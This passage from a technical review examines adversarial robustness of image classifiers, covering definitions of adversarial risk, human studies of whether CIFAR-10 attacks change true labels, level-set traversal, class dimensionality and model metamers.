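Suggala and colleagues also show that the older definition gives the same result as the newer one if, with probability one, no input within ε of a data point has a different best label. This means ε must stay below ε*(x) for practically all the data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) similarly concludes that if the correct label is constant within the allowed set, ordinary and robust training have the same solution given infinite data. Suggala and colleagues prove that when their condition fails, a large enough weight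 on robustness produces a classifier that is no longer Bayes optimal.

They checked this with points from two squares separated by a gap of 2, so every point was at least 1 from the midline. The squares had different majority labels, and 70% of the points in each square had its majority label, so no classifier could have an error below 30%. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 points under the old definition reached that minimum for radii up to 1. At larger radii, the error could rise when robustness had a large weight.

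Under the new definition, a classifier is no longer penalised for responding correctly when an input's meaning changes, but it is also no longer tested on whether it does so. If someone turns a 3 into a 5, the change doesn't count as adversarial, even if the model still answers 3. In the earlier number-line example, with data points at −0.1 and 0.8 and a radius of 0.4, a model with its boundary at 0.3 and a model with the correct boundary both have an adversarial error of zero.

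Bayes optimality does not distinguish the models either, because it concerns only inputs that occur in the data. If the data included points between 0 and 0.3, the faulty model's mistakes would show up in its ordinary error. Altered digits are a problem because datasets rarely contain anything like them.

Suggala and colleagues use the same gap in the data to explain why adversarial training is still necessary. When the data covers only a small part of the input space, many classifiers can label it perfectly but differ elsewhere. In one such setting, they prove that ordinary training reaches zero error on the data but leaves at least 95% of inputs vulnerable to a label-preserving attack. Their definition of adversarial risk penalises this vulnerability but not excessive invariance.

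Recent theory also considers only alterations that preserve the label. *The Fourth Quadrant* measures adversarial sensitivity as the largest change in output that such an alteration of a given size can cause, so the measure excludes cases where the label changes but the model's output does not.

### Comparing each prediction with the label at the same point

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, keep the label-changing inputs in the count and change the answer that they require there. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of each label at x, and q(y|x) the model's estimate. For each x, the usual objective and their replacement, called SCORE (self-consistent robust error), penalise the largest mismatch within the ball:

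- Usual objective: max over x′ of KL(p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x′))
- SCORE: max over x′ of KL(p(y|x′) ‖ q(y|x′))

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The usual objective compares the prediction at x′ with the truth at x, which Pang and colleagues call local invariance, while SCORE compares it with the truth at x′, which they call local equivariance. SCORE is thus a version of "exact in the ball" risk for probabilities, and this risk increases when the prediction stays the same despite a real change in the label.

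Pang and colleagues criticise the usual objective because the true probabilities do not minimise it. In a one-dimensional example with 60,000 training points and a radius of 1, a small network trained on the usual objective did not converge to the true probabilities. The same network trained on SCORE came close, and they attribute the small remaining gap to the network's limited capacity.

The example works because they know the true probabilities at every point. For photographs, SCORE requires knowing how the true label probabilities change as the pixels change. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this with generative methods, but the estimates varied too much to be useful. They instead replaced KL divergence with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which allowed them to prove that

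|R − C| ≤ R_SCORE ≤ R + C

Here R is the usual robust error and R_SCORE is the new one. C is the average, over the data, of the largest change in the true label probabilities within the ball. It depends on the task and the radius but not on the model. The upper bound justifies reducing R as a way to reduce R_SCORE, at least at first. Once R falls below C, however, reducing it further raises the lower bound on R_SCORE. In a one-dimensional test with C at about 0.12, R_SCORE began to rise when R reached roughly that value, even though R was still falling.

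The lower bound also applies to labels that are either right or wrong, if the distance is 0 between equal labels and 1 between different ones. C is then the share of inputs whose correct label can change within the radius. For the certified digit model, the bound shows that at least 75% of digits have an error within the radius, the same minimum as the earlier count of certified digits gave.

In practice, Pang and colleagues still train on the original label throughout the ball. They change existing methods by replacing KL divergence with squared error. The resulting models ranked at the top of RobustBench, but this public leaderboard scores robust accuracy against the original labels, so the ranking does not show whether the models respond to changes in meaning. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) describes correctness throughout a neighbourhood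 as a harder goal than consistency with a correctly labelled centre.

### Limits that depend on the input and the direction

Muthukumar and colleagues replace the fixed radius. They start from a photograph of a rose hip and alter it in several ways, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. With noise, blur or stronger colours, the picture still shows a rose hip, but another alteration changes its class. Because the alterations are all the same size, no fixed radius can include the harmless ones and exclude the harmful one.

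Their alternative, projected displacement, measures how far a change δ moves the input towards another class. A direction u is unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the correct label. Let g(x, u) be the distance to the first such change. The exact version of the measure is the largest value, over all unsafe directions, of

max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of δ in the direction u. If δ changes the label, its own direction is unsafe and its length is at least g, so the measure is at least 1. Every change that scores below 1 therefore preserves the label, and requiring a constant answer for such changes cannot force an invariance error.

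Ensuring safety in this way rules out some harmless changes. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance m from x and input values are unbounded. A change parallel to the boundary never alters the label, however large it is. But some unsafe directions run diagonally towards the boundary. A parallel change has a component along these directions, so it scores above 1 once its length exceeds 2m.

Computing the exact version requires the oracle, since g depends on the true boundary. The practical version uses the directions from x towards training images with other labels as its unsafe directions. Muthukumar and colleagues report that, in tests on ImageNet, large amounts of noise, blur and compression received small scores, while changes that alter the label did not. The method was competitive with DreamSim, a leading learned measure of visual similarity, and needs no training of its own.

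A measure based on whole-image directions could still have difficulty when a small object is replaced. Suppose a training photograph of a pineapple is 130 away from the goldfinch photograph in ℓ2, a typical distance between ImageNet pictures, and matches the altered picture exactly where the pineapple replaces the bird. The replacement, of size 19, then moves the picture 19²/130, or about 2.8, toward the training photograph. That is only 2% of the distance, because most of the difference between the two photographs is in the background. The measure could therefore give the pineapple a low score even though the bird is gone. Muthukumar and colleagues let users add masks that mark the important parts of an image, which might correct this, but a person or another model then has to identify those parts.

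## Whether the standard CIFAR-10 radius already changes labels

The altered MNIST digits needed radii of 0.3 or 0.4, but benchmarks for natural images use much smaller ones. The most common is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as horse, dog and ship. This radius lets an attacker change each colour value by up to about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1, roughly a tenth of the smaller MNIST radius.

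Researchers usually assume that changes this small do not alter the correct label. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses this radius and assumes that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. If that is true, 100% robust accuracy is possible in principle, and any shortfall is due to the model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) disputes the assumption, based on a prediction about very large networks and a small test on people.

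### A predicted ceiling near 90%

When the team began, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 71%. To find out whether larger networks and more data would close the gap, they fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from the resources used to train it. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from generators of varying quality, so the formulas also include a measure of how closely the images resemble real ones.

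For synthetic images of perfect quality, the formula behind the team's headline prediction is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and L is a loss that combines performance on ordinary and attacked images. With 316 million parameters and 100 million images, the first two terms are about 0.06 and 0.14, so L is about 0.68. Both terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but the 0.48 remains.

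The team converted loss L to accuracy under attack with the line 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which they fitted to their trained models. A loss of 0.68 corresponds to an accuracy of about 75%, and the floor of 0.48 to about 90%. If the formula is right, no amount of computing would take this kind of training past about 90%. The team also puts human performance near 90%, and reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

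The ceiling is a long extrapolation, since the best network the team trained reached 74%. It also depends on the formula and the images used. A second formula in the paper has a floor of 0.52, which the same straight line converts to a ceiling of about 87%. With images from one of the best existing generators, the first formula has a floor of 0.56, which gives a ceiling of about 84%.

The floor in the fitted curve may come from the general design and training method that all the networks shared. It may also exist because some attacked images no longer show what their labels say, in which case a classifier could match the label only by luck or by ignoring the change. The team had people look at the images to test this second explanation.

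### Three people and 2,629 images

The images came from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, run against the team's best network. Under attack, the network still classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly, a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three people then labelled the other 2,629 attacked images, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high, and afterwards labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images as a fourth participant.

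The three people worked at their own pace over several days, so lack of time cannot explain their mistakes, though it might explain mistakes in the study by Gaziv and colleagues, where people viewed the images only briefly.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy at 90.46%, but they did not measure it directly. They assume that participants would have correctly labelled all 7,371 images they never saw, and add the roughly 1,675 of the other 2,629 (64%) that participants got right on average. GPT-4 got 44% of those 2,629 right.

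The team then counted each of the 2,629 images as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The remaining 727 were invalid, which is 28% of the images the network got wrong and 7.3% of the test set. Including GPT-4 cannot have inflated the number of invalid images, because under this rule an extra participant can only move images from invalid to valid.

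The CIFAR-10 results rest on the judgments of three people, all members of the research team, whereas the MNIST study had 40 evaluators. The three knew that the images came from attacks, and the web page they used had a running score of how often their answers matched the network's. Testing thousands of images does not make up for having so few observers, none of them independent, so the percentages are less reliable than they look. The team acknowledges the small number of evaluators as a limitation.

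Another problem is that the attack does not account for all the human errors. Participants were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones. Whether that means percentage points or a proportion, it implies that they misread between 11% and 15% of the unaltered photographs. These pictures are hard for people as well as for the network, which misclassifies 632 of the test images without an attack. The team's own estimation method would put human accuracy without an attack at about 96% or 97%. The attack therefore accounts for roughly six of the nine and a half points by which people fell short of 100%, and some of the 727 "invalid" images may have been unreadable from the start.

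The paper treats the similarity between the estimated human accuracy and the predicted ceiling as support for both. I would not put much weight on it, because the human figure is for attacks on one network with a robust accuracy of 74%, while the ceiling is for a network of unlimited size, and attacks on that network would produce different images.

Removing the 727 images barely changes the gap between the network and humans, which stays at about 17 points. The network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. The other 1,902 images the network misclassified still showed their original class clearly enough to pass the team's test, so most of the network's failures at this radius are ordinary sensitivity errors.

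### Two errors in the score

Suppose an attack alters a photograph of a horse until people see a dog. Robust accuracy still uses the label "horse", and this can distort the score in two ways:

- If the model answers "dog", it has read the new image correctly, but the benchmark counts a failure.
- If the model answers "horse", it has made an invariance error, but the benchmark counts a success.

The human study measures only the first distortion. Participants saw only images on which the network's prediction differed from the original label, so the study could not find cases where the network kept a label that had become wrong. Any such cases would be among the 7,371 images that nobody checked. Checking those images would still be a weak test, because AutoAttack searches for changes that alter the network's prediction, not people's. A test comparable to the hand-altered MNIST digits would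 need photographs that someone had altered within 8/255 until people saw a different class.

Even the first distortion affects only some of the invalid images. The team calls 39% of them, about 284, "deceptive", meaning that the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The benchmark penalises the network for agreeing with people on these images. The others are mostly "ambiguous" images with no clear object, similar to the unlabelable inputs that Tramèr and colleagues exclude from their definition. The evidence that images change from one recognisable class to another therefore covers about 2.8% of the test set, well below the 10% in the paper's summary.

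A difference of 2.8 points can still affect a ranking. A network that behaved identically except for keeping the original label on those 284 images would make 284 invariance errors, but its robust accuracy would be 2.8 points higher, at about 76.5%. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, the team's network is in first place, 2.6 points ahead of the fourth-placed model.

The argument that the certified MNIST model must make errors does not apply here, because it requires some of the certified images to be ones whose label can change. According to RobustBench, the CIFAR-10 model that Zhang and colleagues trained with their certification method has a provable robust accuracy of only 32.24% at 8/255. Even if the label can change on 7% of images rather than 3%, none of those images need be among the certified 32%.

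The bound of Pang and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because it implies that lowering robust error is counterproductive only once the error falls below the share of inputs whose label can change. The best CIFAR-10 network has a robust error of 26%, far above the estimates of 3% or 7% for that share. These estimates are uncertain and could be too low, since AutoAttack is not designed to change what people see. But unless they are several times too low, CIFAR-10 models have not yet reached the point where better scores must come with more invariance errors.

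Harm during training is still possible, since networks trained on MNIST agreed less with people even at small radii. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like either a horse or a dog after a ten-step training attack. Training on such images with the label "horse" would teach a network to ignore a change that people notice. The team calls this result preliminary and does not estimate how often such images occur.

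### Changes beyond 8/255

Evidence that small changes can alter a photograph's class is stronger at radii larger than the CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. The shower-curtain pattern that Tramèr and colleagues cite is 16/255 in size, twice that radius. If spread evenly over a photograph, the largest changes in the main tests of Gaziv and colleagues would be about 20/255 per colour value, two and a half times the radius.

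The comparison is rough, because Gaziv and colleagues used an ℓ2 limit and ImageNet photographs have far more pixels in which to draw a new object. However, their image changes affected people only when an adversarially trained network guided them, and the CIFAR-10 team likewise attacked a highly robust network. As networks become more robust, attacks on them may produce more images whose true label has changed, and the benchmark's assumption would then fail most often for its top-ranked models.

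Addepalli and colleagues tried to train at larger radii without assuming that every perturbation preserves the label. For images likely to have changed class, they used the model's own predictions as labels. This lets the training label change with the image, but those predictions may be wrong.

This did not hurt their results on the usual benchmark. Their larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, has a robust accuracy of 58.04% at 8/255 on RobustBench, the highest listed for that architecture without additional training images. But this accuracy is measured against the original labels, so it does not account for invariance errors.

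### Later evidence and the leaderboard

Fort (2025) reports a second observation at 8/255 in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Other researchers had reported breaking a defence that Fort co-designed, but a programming error had let their changes to the images reach as much as 160/255. Fort repeated the attack within the 8/255 limit and showed two of the successful images to a lecture audience in November 2024, with a short list of classes to choose from. Most of the audience agreed with the model that the altered image of a house showed a road and the altered image of the sea showed a mountain.

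Fort gives no counts, chose the two images himself and was defending his own model, so this is more an illustration than an experiment and does not establish how often such changes occur. Fort also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Salvatore and colleagues, which keeps the usual assumption that the changes do not fool people.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which people judged whether photographs had been altered. Its introductory example of a "highly perturbed" image had a change of 8/255. The survey measures whether people can see a change, but they may still recognise a visibly altered bird as the same bird.

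The leaderboard has hardly changed since the human study. In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 73.71% network first. A modified version of it, MeanSparse, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduces this to 73.10%, which puts it second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust models in this part of the leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024. Bunzel recommends that researchers also report how much less accurate a robust model is than an undefended one on unaltered images. That would reveal a real drawback of robustness, but a model can match an undefended one on unaltered images and still give the same output when an image's meaning changes, as the MNIST models did.

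Bartoldson and colleagues put some of their attacked images in a public online quiz so that others could add their judgements to those of the three participants. As of October 2026, no larger repeat of the study seems to have appeared.

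## How far regions of constant prediction extend

Researchers using a benchmark radius such as 8/255 look for errors only within it, but a network's prediction can stay the same far outside it. Metameric sampling found distant images with identical logits, though only for an invertible network. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for ordinary networks that starts from a photograph and moves towards a picture of something else while keeping the network's confidence high. Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise instead and measure the spread of inputs that a network confidently assigns to the same class. The two groups' results for adversarially trained networks seem to conflict.

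### Directions that leave the confidence unchanged

A network gives each input a probability, or confidence, for a class such as "goose". The inputs with the same confidence in that class form a level set, and those with at least a given confidence form a superlevel set. If a path stays inside the superlevel set for 80%, the network labels every image along it "goose".

The gradient of the confidence p points in the direction in which p rises fastest. A small step v changes p by about ∇p · v. Ordinary attacks move along the gradient, or against it, because this changes p most for a step of a given length. A step at right angles to the gradient makes the product zero, so it leaves p almost unchanged. For a two-pixel image with gradient (3, 4), the step (0.03, 0.04) raises p by about 0.25, while the equally long step (0.04, −0.03) changes it by about 0.12 − 0.12 = 0.

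If a path γ(t) stays inside a level set of p, then p(γ(t)) is constant, so its rate of change, ∇p(γ(t)) · γ′(t), is zero at every point. The path is therefore always at right angles to the local gradient.

An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, and 150,527 independent directions of change leave the confidence unchanged to a first approximation. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a level set has one dimension fewer than the input space if the gradient is not zero anywhere on it. They acknowledge that having level sets means little by itself. A perfect classifier with a smooth confidence function would have them too, but its goose region would contain only pictures of geese. The test is whether a network's goose region also contains pictures of other things.

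### One step of Level Set Traversal

The method, Level Set Traversal, takes a source photograph and a target photograph from another class. On ImageNet, each step works as follows:

1. Subtract the current image from the target, which gives the difference Δx.
2. Compute the gradient g of the network's loss for the source class, and remove the part of Δx that lies along g. This leaves Δx − (g · Δx / ‖g‖²) g.
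3. Move the image by 1% of what is left.
4. Add a small correction that raises the confidence in the source class, changing no colour value by more than 0.002.
5. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below its value for the source photograph. Otherwise repeat, up to 400 times.

The correction is needed because the gradient's direction changes as the image changes, so even a step at right angles to the gradient can lower the model's confidence.

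Removing the gradient's direction usually eliminates very little of the intended movement in an image with 150,528 values, but it can eliminate most of it in an image with two pixels. If g is (3, 4) and Δx is (5, 5), only (0.8, −0.6) is left. A straight walk that covers 1% of the remaining distance at each step would leave 37% of the distance after 100 steps and 1.8% after 400. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs with a normally trained ResNet-50, the root-mean-square (RMS) difference from the target, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, was 0.141 after 100 steps, 0.052 after 200 and 0.008 after 400. The difference shrank at close to the rate for a straight walk, which implies that it started at about 0.39.

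Without the correction, the walks ended with an average RMS difference of 0.093, about a quarter of the initial distance. A correction of at most 0.0002 per step reduced the difference to 0.007. On average, the walk could therefore cover about three quarters of the distance by avoiding the gradient's direction, which is good evidence of invariance. The last quarter required pushes towards the source class, much like those of an ordinary attack.

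### From a goose to a terrier

In one example, the source is a photograph of a goose and the target is one of a Scottish terrier. A normally trained ResNet-50 labels every image along the path "goose" with very high confidence, including the last one, which clearly shows a dog. Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated this for every ordered pair of five photographs (the goose, the terrier, a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver). With both a normal and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the final images looked almost identical to their targets. With the adversarially trained network, traces of the source sometimes remained, such as a faint terrier in the picture of the meerkat.

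They then used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with five random targets, and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, each with one target from each of the nine other classes. The adversarially trained networks had learned to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, unlike ResNet-50.

| Network | Confidence in source photograph | RMS difference from target | Mean confidence on straight paths | Mean confidence in triangles |
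|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, normal | 99% | 0.008 | 96% | 56% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 88% | 0.029 | 93% | 83% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, normal | 85% | 0.011 | 94% | 68% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 76% | 0.046 | 73% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, normal | 99% | 0.020 | 98.5% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, three adversarially trained WideResNets | 63–75% | 0.109–0.127 | 77–88% | 79–89% |

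Each straight path runs from the source photograph to the final image of one walk. Each triangle has the source photograph and two final images as its corners, and every point in it is a weighted average of those three images. The triangles therefore show how far the region extends between two paths.

No one outside the team labelled the final images. This hardly matters for the normal networks, because their final images look like the target photograph, with an RMS difference of 0.008 (about 2/255). The final images for the adversarially trained DeiT-S are less clear because they contain visible traces of the source, but they still resemble the target much more.

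The 2019 definition sets no limit on distance, so these images would count as invariance-based examples if it is applied to the decision. They fall far outside the bounded definition for any usual radius, because the typical change from source to target is about 0.39 per colour value, some 25 times the 4/255 used to train the robust ImageNet networks.

### Straight paths and dips in confidence

Balasubramanian and colleagues call the regions "star-like" because straight arms of high confidence extend from one photograph towards pictures from many other classes. They suggest there could be as many arms as images in all the other classes, but they tested only five or nine per photograph. Confidence falls quickly just past the image at the end of each arm.

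Their explanation for the straight paths uses networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into pieces within which every class score changes at a constant rate in a given direction. A straight line keeps a score constant if it is at right angles to the score's gradient in every piece it crosses. For a line that crosses n pieces, this typically leaves d − n dimensions of possible directions, where d is the number of input values. With 150,528 values, a line could cross thousands of pieces before running out of suitable directions. The argument makes long paths of constant confidence plausible, but it does not explain why they lead to images of terriers.

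As with matched logits, the final image can also be seen as a failure of sensitivity, since it differs very little from a real photograph of a terrier. The walk differs from an ordinary attack in its path, along which the network's confidence in "goose" stayed high while the goose disappeared from the picture.

An ordinary attack does not produce such a path. The team used a targeted attack on 1,000 pairs of photographs to make a ResNet-50 give one photograph in each pair the class of the other. The network was confident on both the attacked photograph and the other photograph, but its median confidence fell almost to zero along the straight line between them.

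Two images can lie in the same connected region even if the network's confidence dips on the straight line between them. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, found ways around such dips in GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet classifier. They took the least confident point on the line, moved it at right angles to the line until the network was confident there, and connected it to each image with a new straight line. Between real photographs of the same class, one detour could keep the confidence above 99.9%. Between a real photograph and an attacked one, they had to repeat the procedure on each part of the path. They found a path for every pair they tested.

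The straight lines did differ consistently. Across 5,000 pairs of real photographs from the same class, the highest loss on the line had a median of 1.79, or a confidence of about 17%. For 5,000 pairs of a real and an attacked photograph, the median was 5.99, or about 0.25%. So confidence often drops sharply even between two real photographs of one class, yet it stays high along the whole line from the goose to an image that shows a terrier. The networks and measures differ, but this suggests that the straight arms result from the way the walk shapes its final image and are not typical of the region.

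Vrabel and colleagues also used the dips to detect attacks, by measuring the loss along a line from the input to a reference image of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, their detector was 93.7% accurate against the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the stronger attacks. An attacker who knew the reference image could try to evade the detector by using that image as the source for Level Set Traversal, which tends to produce lines without a dip. Vrabel and colleagues did not test this.

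Connecting paths were also found in an untrained ResNet-18, which suggests that connectedness comes partly from the large number of input dimensions rather than from training. The proposed explanation divides the input space into small cubes and groups them by the network's output. In high dimensions, each cube has so many neighbours that cubes with similar outputs are likely to form continuous chains. The proof sketch assumes that the outputs of neighbouring cubes are independent, which is admittedly unrealistic. But if the explanation is right, a connected path from a goose image to a dog image is less remarkable than the network classifying the dog image as a goose at all.

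### Whether adversarial training enlarges the region

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has 83% confidence inside the triangles, compared with 56% for the normally trained one, even though it is less confident about the source photographs. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes under-sensitivity worse, even far beyond the training radius.

The two sets of triangles are not quite comparable, because the robust network's final images remain further from their targets. Ending a walk early makes a triangle smaller and keeps its corners more like the source. For the normal ResNet-50, stopping after 100 steps instead of 400 raised the average confidence in the triangles from 56% to 91%. After 200 steps, its final images were about as visually different from their targets as the robust network's were after 400 (0.064 and 0.057 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual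 similarity). Its average confidence in the triangles was then 70%, which reduces the gap between the two networks from 27 points to about 13.

The CIFAR-10 comparison is weaker because the robust networks stopped at an RMS difference more than five times the normal network's, and nobody ran the normal network with earlier stopping points. One of the three robust networks also has a lower average confidence in its triangles than the normal network (79% against 86%).

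The robust CIFAR-10 networks have a clearer advantage on another of the paper's measures. Their confidence fell by at most 0.1 from its value for the source photograph across more than 99% of each triangle, compared with 81% for the normal network. But the networks start from very different confidence levels. A network with 63% confidence in its source photographs passes this test at 53%, while the normal network must have at least 89%.

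The adversarially trained DeiT-S is an exception to the trend that adversarial training enlarges the region. Its triangle confidence is lower than the normal DeiT-S's (59% against 68%), and the walk ended farther from the targets than on any other ImageNet network, at an LPIPS distance of 0.219. Support for the trend therefore comes mainly from one pair of ResNet-50s. There is broader evidence that regions extend far beyond the training radius, because every robust network still assigned substantial confidence to the source class on images that looked much more like the target.

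### Counting the dimensions of a class

Level Set Traversal follows the region outward from a chosen photograph, whereas Salvatore and colleagues sample it without photographs. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To draw a sample, their program starts with uniformly random pixel values, repeatedly changes them to raise the class's probability, and stops as soon as it passes 90%.

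They then measure the spread of up to a million samples with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because one direction accounts for most of the variation. Doubling the width of the whole cloud of samples does not change the ratio.

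The participation ratio, an estimate of dimension, was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and no adversarial robustness. It was about 10 for real photographs of a CIFAR-10 class. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, showed the same trend.

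The samples also looked different in more robust networks. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios for the ten classes were between 1,397 and 3,016, and all the samples looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios for dogs, horses and deer were 133, 140 and 80, and people could recognise the animals in the samples. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs.

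Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so they sampled images whose similarity to a given text was at least 0.6. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. For "a photo of a bedroom" and similar texts, the participation ratio was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528. A string of random letters gave an indistinguishable ratio, and the samples for both kinds of text looked like noise. A high similarity score therefore doesn't guarantee that an image shows what the text describes, or that the text describes anything.

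### Dimension, size and distance

The participation ratio of 3,060 is high because the samples are still mostly the noise they started from. Uniform noise varies equally and independently in every pixel, so the starting images already have a ratio of nearly 3,072. With a standard network, the program moves them only a very short distance to reach 90% confidence. The high ratio shows that almost any noise image is close to an input that the network confidently puts in the chosen class, but it does not measure how much of the input space the class occupies.

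Salvatore and colleagues describe the region where a network has more than 90% confidence in a given class as filling nearly all of image space. The regions for all ten classes cannot each fill nearly all of the volume, because a network cannot have more than 90% confidence in two classes for the same image. The description makes more sense if it means that nearly every image is close to every class's region, which would explain why small changes are enough to fool standard networks.

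They support this with a model in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. For a random point and a randomly placed ellipsoid, the expected squared distance is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The number 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1, so each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds that much. With D = 3,072, an ellipsoid with no extent in any direction is at a squared distance of 512, the same as another random point. One with all 3,072 dimensions is at a squared distance of nearly zero if R is at least 22.6. But if R is close to zero, the result is again about 512, whatever the number of dimensions. Having many dimensions brings the region close to other points only if it is also wide.

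In the real networks, the squared distance from noise to the samples ranged from nearly zero, for the highest participation ratios, to about 600 for the lowest. Starting from photographs of other classes gave slightly smaller distances with the same pattern across networks. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become robust without reducing the dimension of their classes. Robustness could also cause the lower dimension. Adversarial training makes it harder to change a network's answer with small alterations, so the program must change the noise more. The samples may then share more structure and vary in fewer directions.

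### Why confident noise is not an invariance-based example

Most of these samples do not meet the bounded definition of an invariance-based example, because noise belongs to the un-labelable class. The program also starts from noise instead of a correctly classified photograph, and it is designed to change the network's output.

Noise is far from a photograph. Replacing every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph with uniform noise gives an expected squared distance of at least 3,072/12 = 256, or about 16 in the ℓ2 norm, while changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of only about 1.7. The recognisable samples from the most robust networks have valid labels, but the networks give them those same labels, so they are not errors.

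### Fewer dimensions and greater reach

According to Balasubramanian and colleagues, adversarially trained networks tend to stay confident over larger areas, while Salvatore and colleagues find that these networks' classes have fewer dimensions. Both findings can be right because the two studies measure different properties of different sets of images.

The confidence thresholds are one reason. Robust CIFAR-10 networks typically give correctly classified test photographs only 60% to 70% confidence, so most of those photographs fall outside the perceptual manifold, which requires more than 90%. The triangles start at a photograph, and their confidence measures compare each point with the network's confidence at that photograph, which averaged 63% for one robust network. Most of the region around that network's photographs would therefore not appear among the noise samples, even if it extended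 a long way.

How far a region extends is also separate from how many dimensions it has. A long, thin rod extends further than a small ball but in fewer directions. A triangle has only two dimensions, so a set with a participation ratio of 250 can contain large triangles. The ratio ignores overall size, so a lower value does not show that a region has become smaller.

Adversarial training might thus make a class's region narrower in directions that look like noise and wider in directions that lead from one photograph to another. This would fit both results, but the evidence for it is weak. As robustness increases, the samples contain more of the large-scale patterns typical of photographs. But when Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the samples with those in real photographs, the two sets matched only slightly better than chance, even for the most robust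 networks.

A direct test would measure both properties on the same networks, starting from photographs and using the same confidence threshold. Neither study does this, although both include CIFAR-10 networks trained with the same three methods.

The link between robustness and dimension also depends on the kind of robustness. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study that shares two authors with the perceptual manifold paper, found the opposite trend. The researchers searched random slices of the input space for an image with 50% confidence in a chosen class, and recorded how many dimensions a slice needed for the search to usually succeed. If a slice with few dimensions is enough, the region for that class must extend in many dimensions. For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, fewer than 72 of the 3,072 dimensions were enough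 for every class, so each class had an effective dimension above 3,000.

In their comparison, networks that were more robust to random noise and to 15 common kinds of image corruption had classes with more dimensions. The comparison did not test adversarial robustness, so the result does not contradict the later trend. Random noise moves an image in an arbitrary direction, while an attacker searches for the worst one, so a network can get better at handling noise without becoming harder to attack.

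Fort and colleagues also found that training on randomly shuffled labels reduced the dimension of the classes. Such a network memorises its training images and learns nothing that applies to new ones, so a lower dimension alone does not show that a network's classes have become more like people's.

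## Model metamers tested on human observers

Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and stopped as soon as a network assigned a class with high confidence. A search from noise can also use a stricter criterion, requiring the final image to reproduce a whole layer's activations for one particular photograph. If people cannot tell from the final image what the photograph showed, the network's invariances differ from theirs.

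In vision science, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to people because they produce the same response at some stage of the visual system, as some mixtures of coloured light do. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) built metamers for networks that recognise objects or speech, then asked people to name what they saw or heard.

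### Building a metamer from noise

The procedure works on any stage of a network through which a program can compute gradients:

1. Run a natural image or sound through the network and record all the activations at the chosen stage, A.
2. Run random noise through the network and record its activations at the same stage, A′.
3. Adjust the noise to reduce the mismatch ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖, without changing the network.
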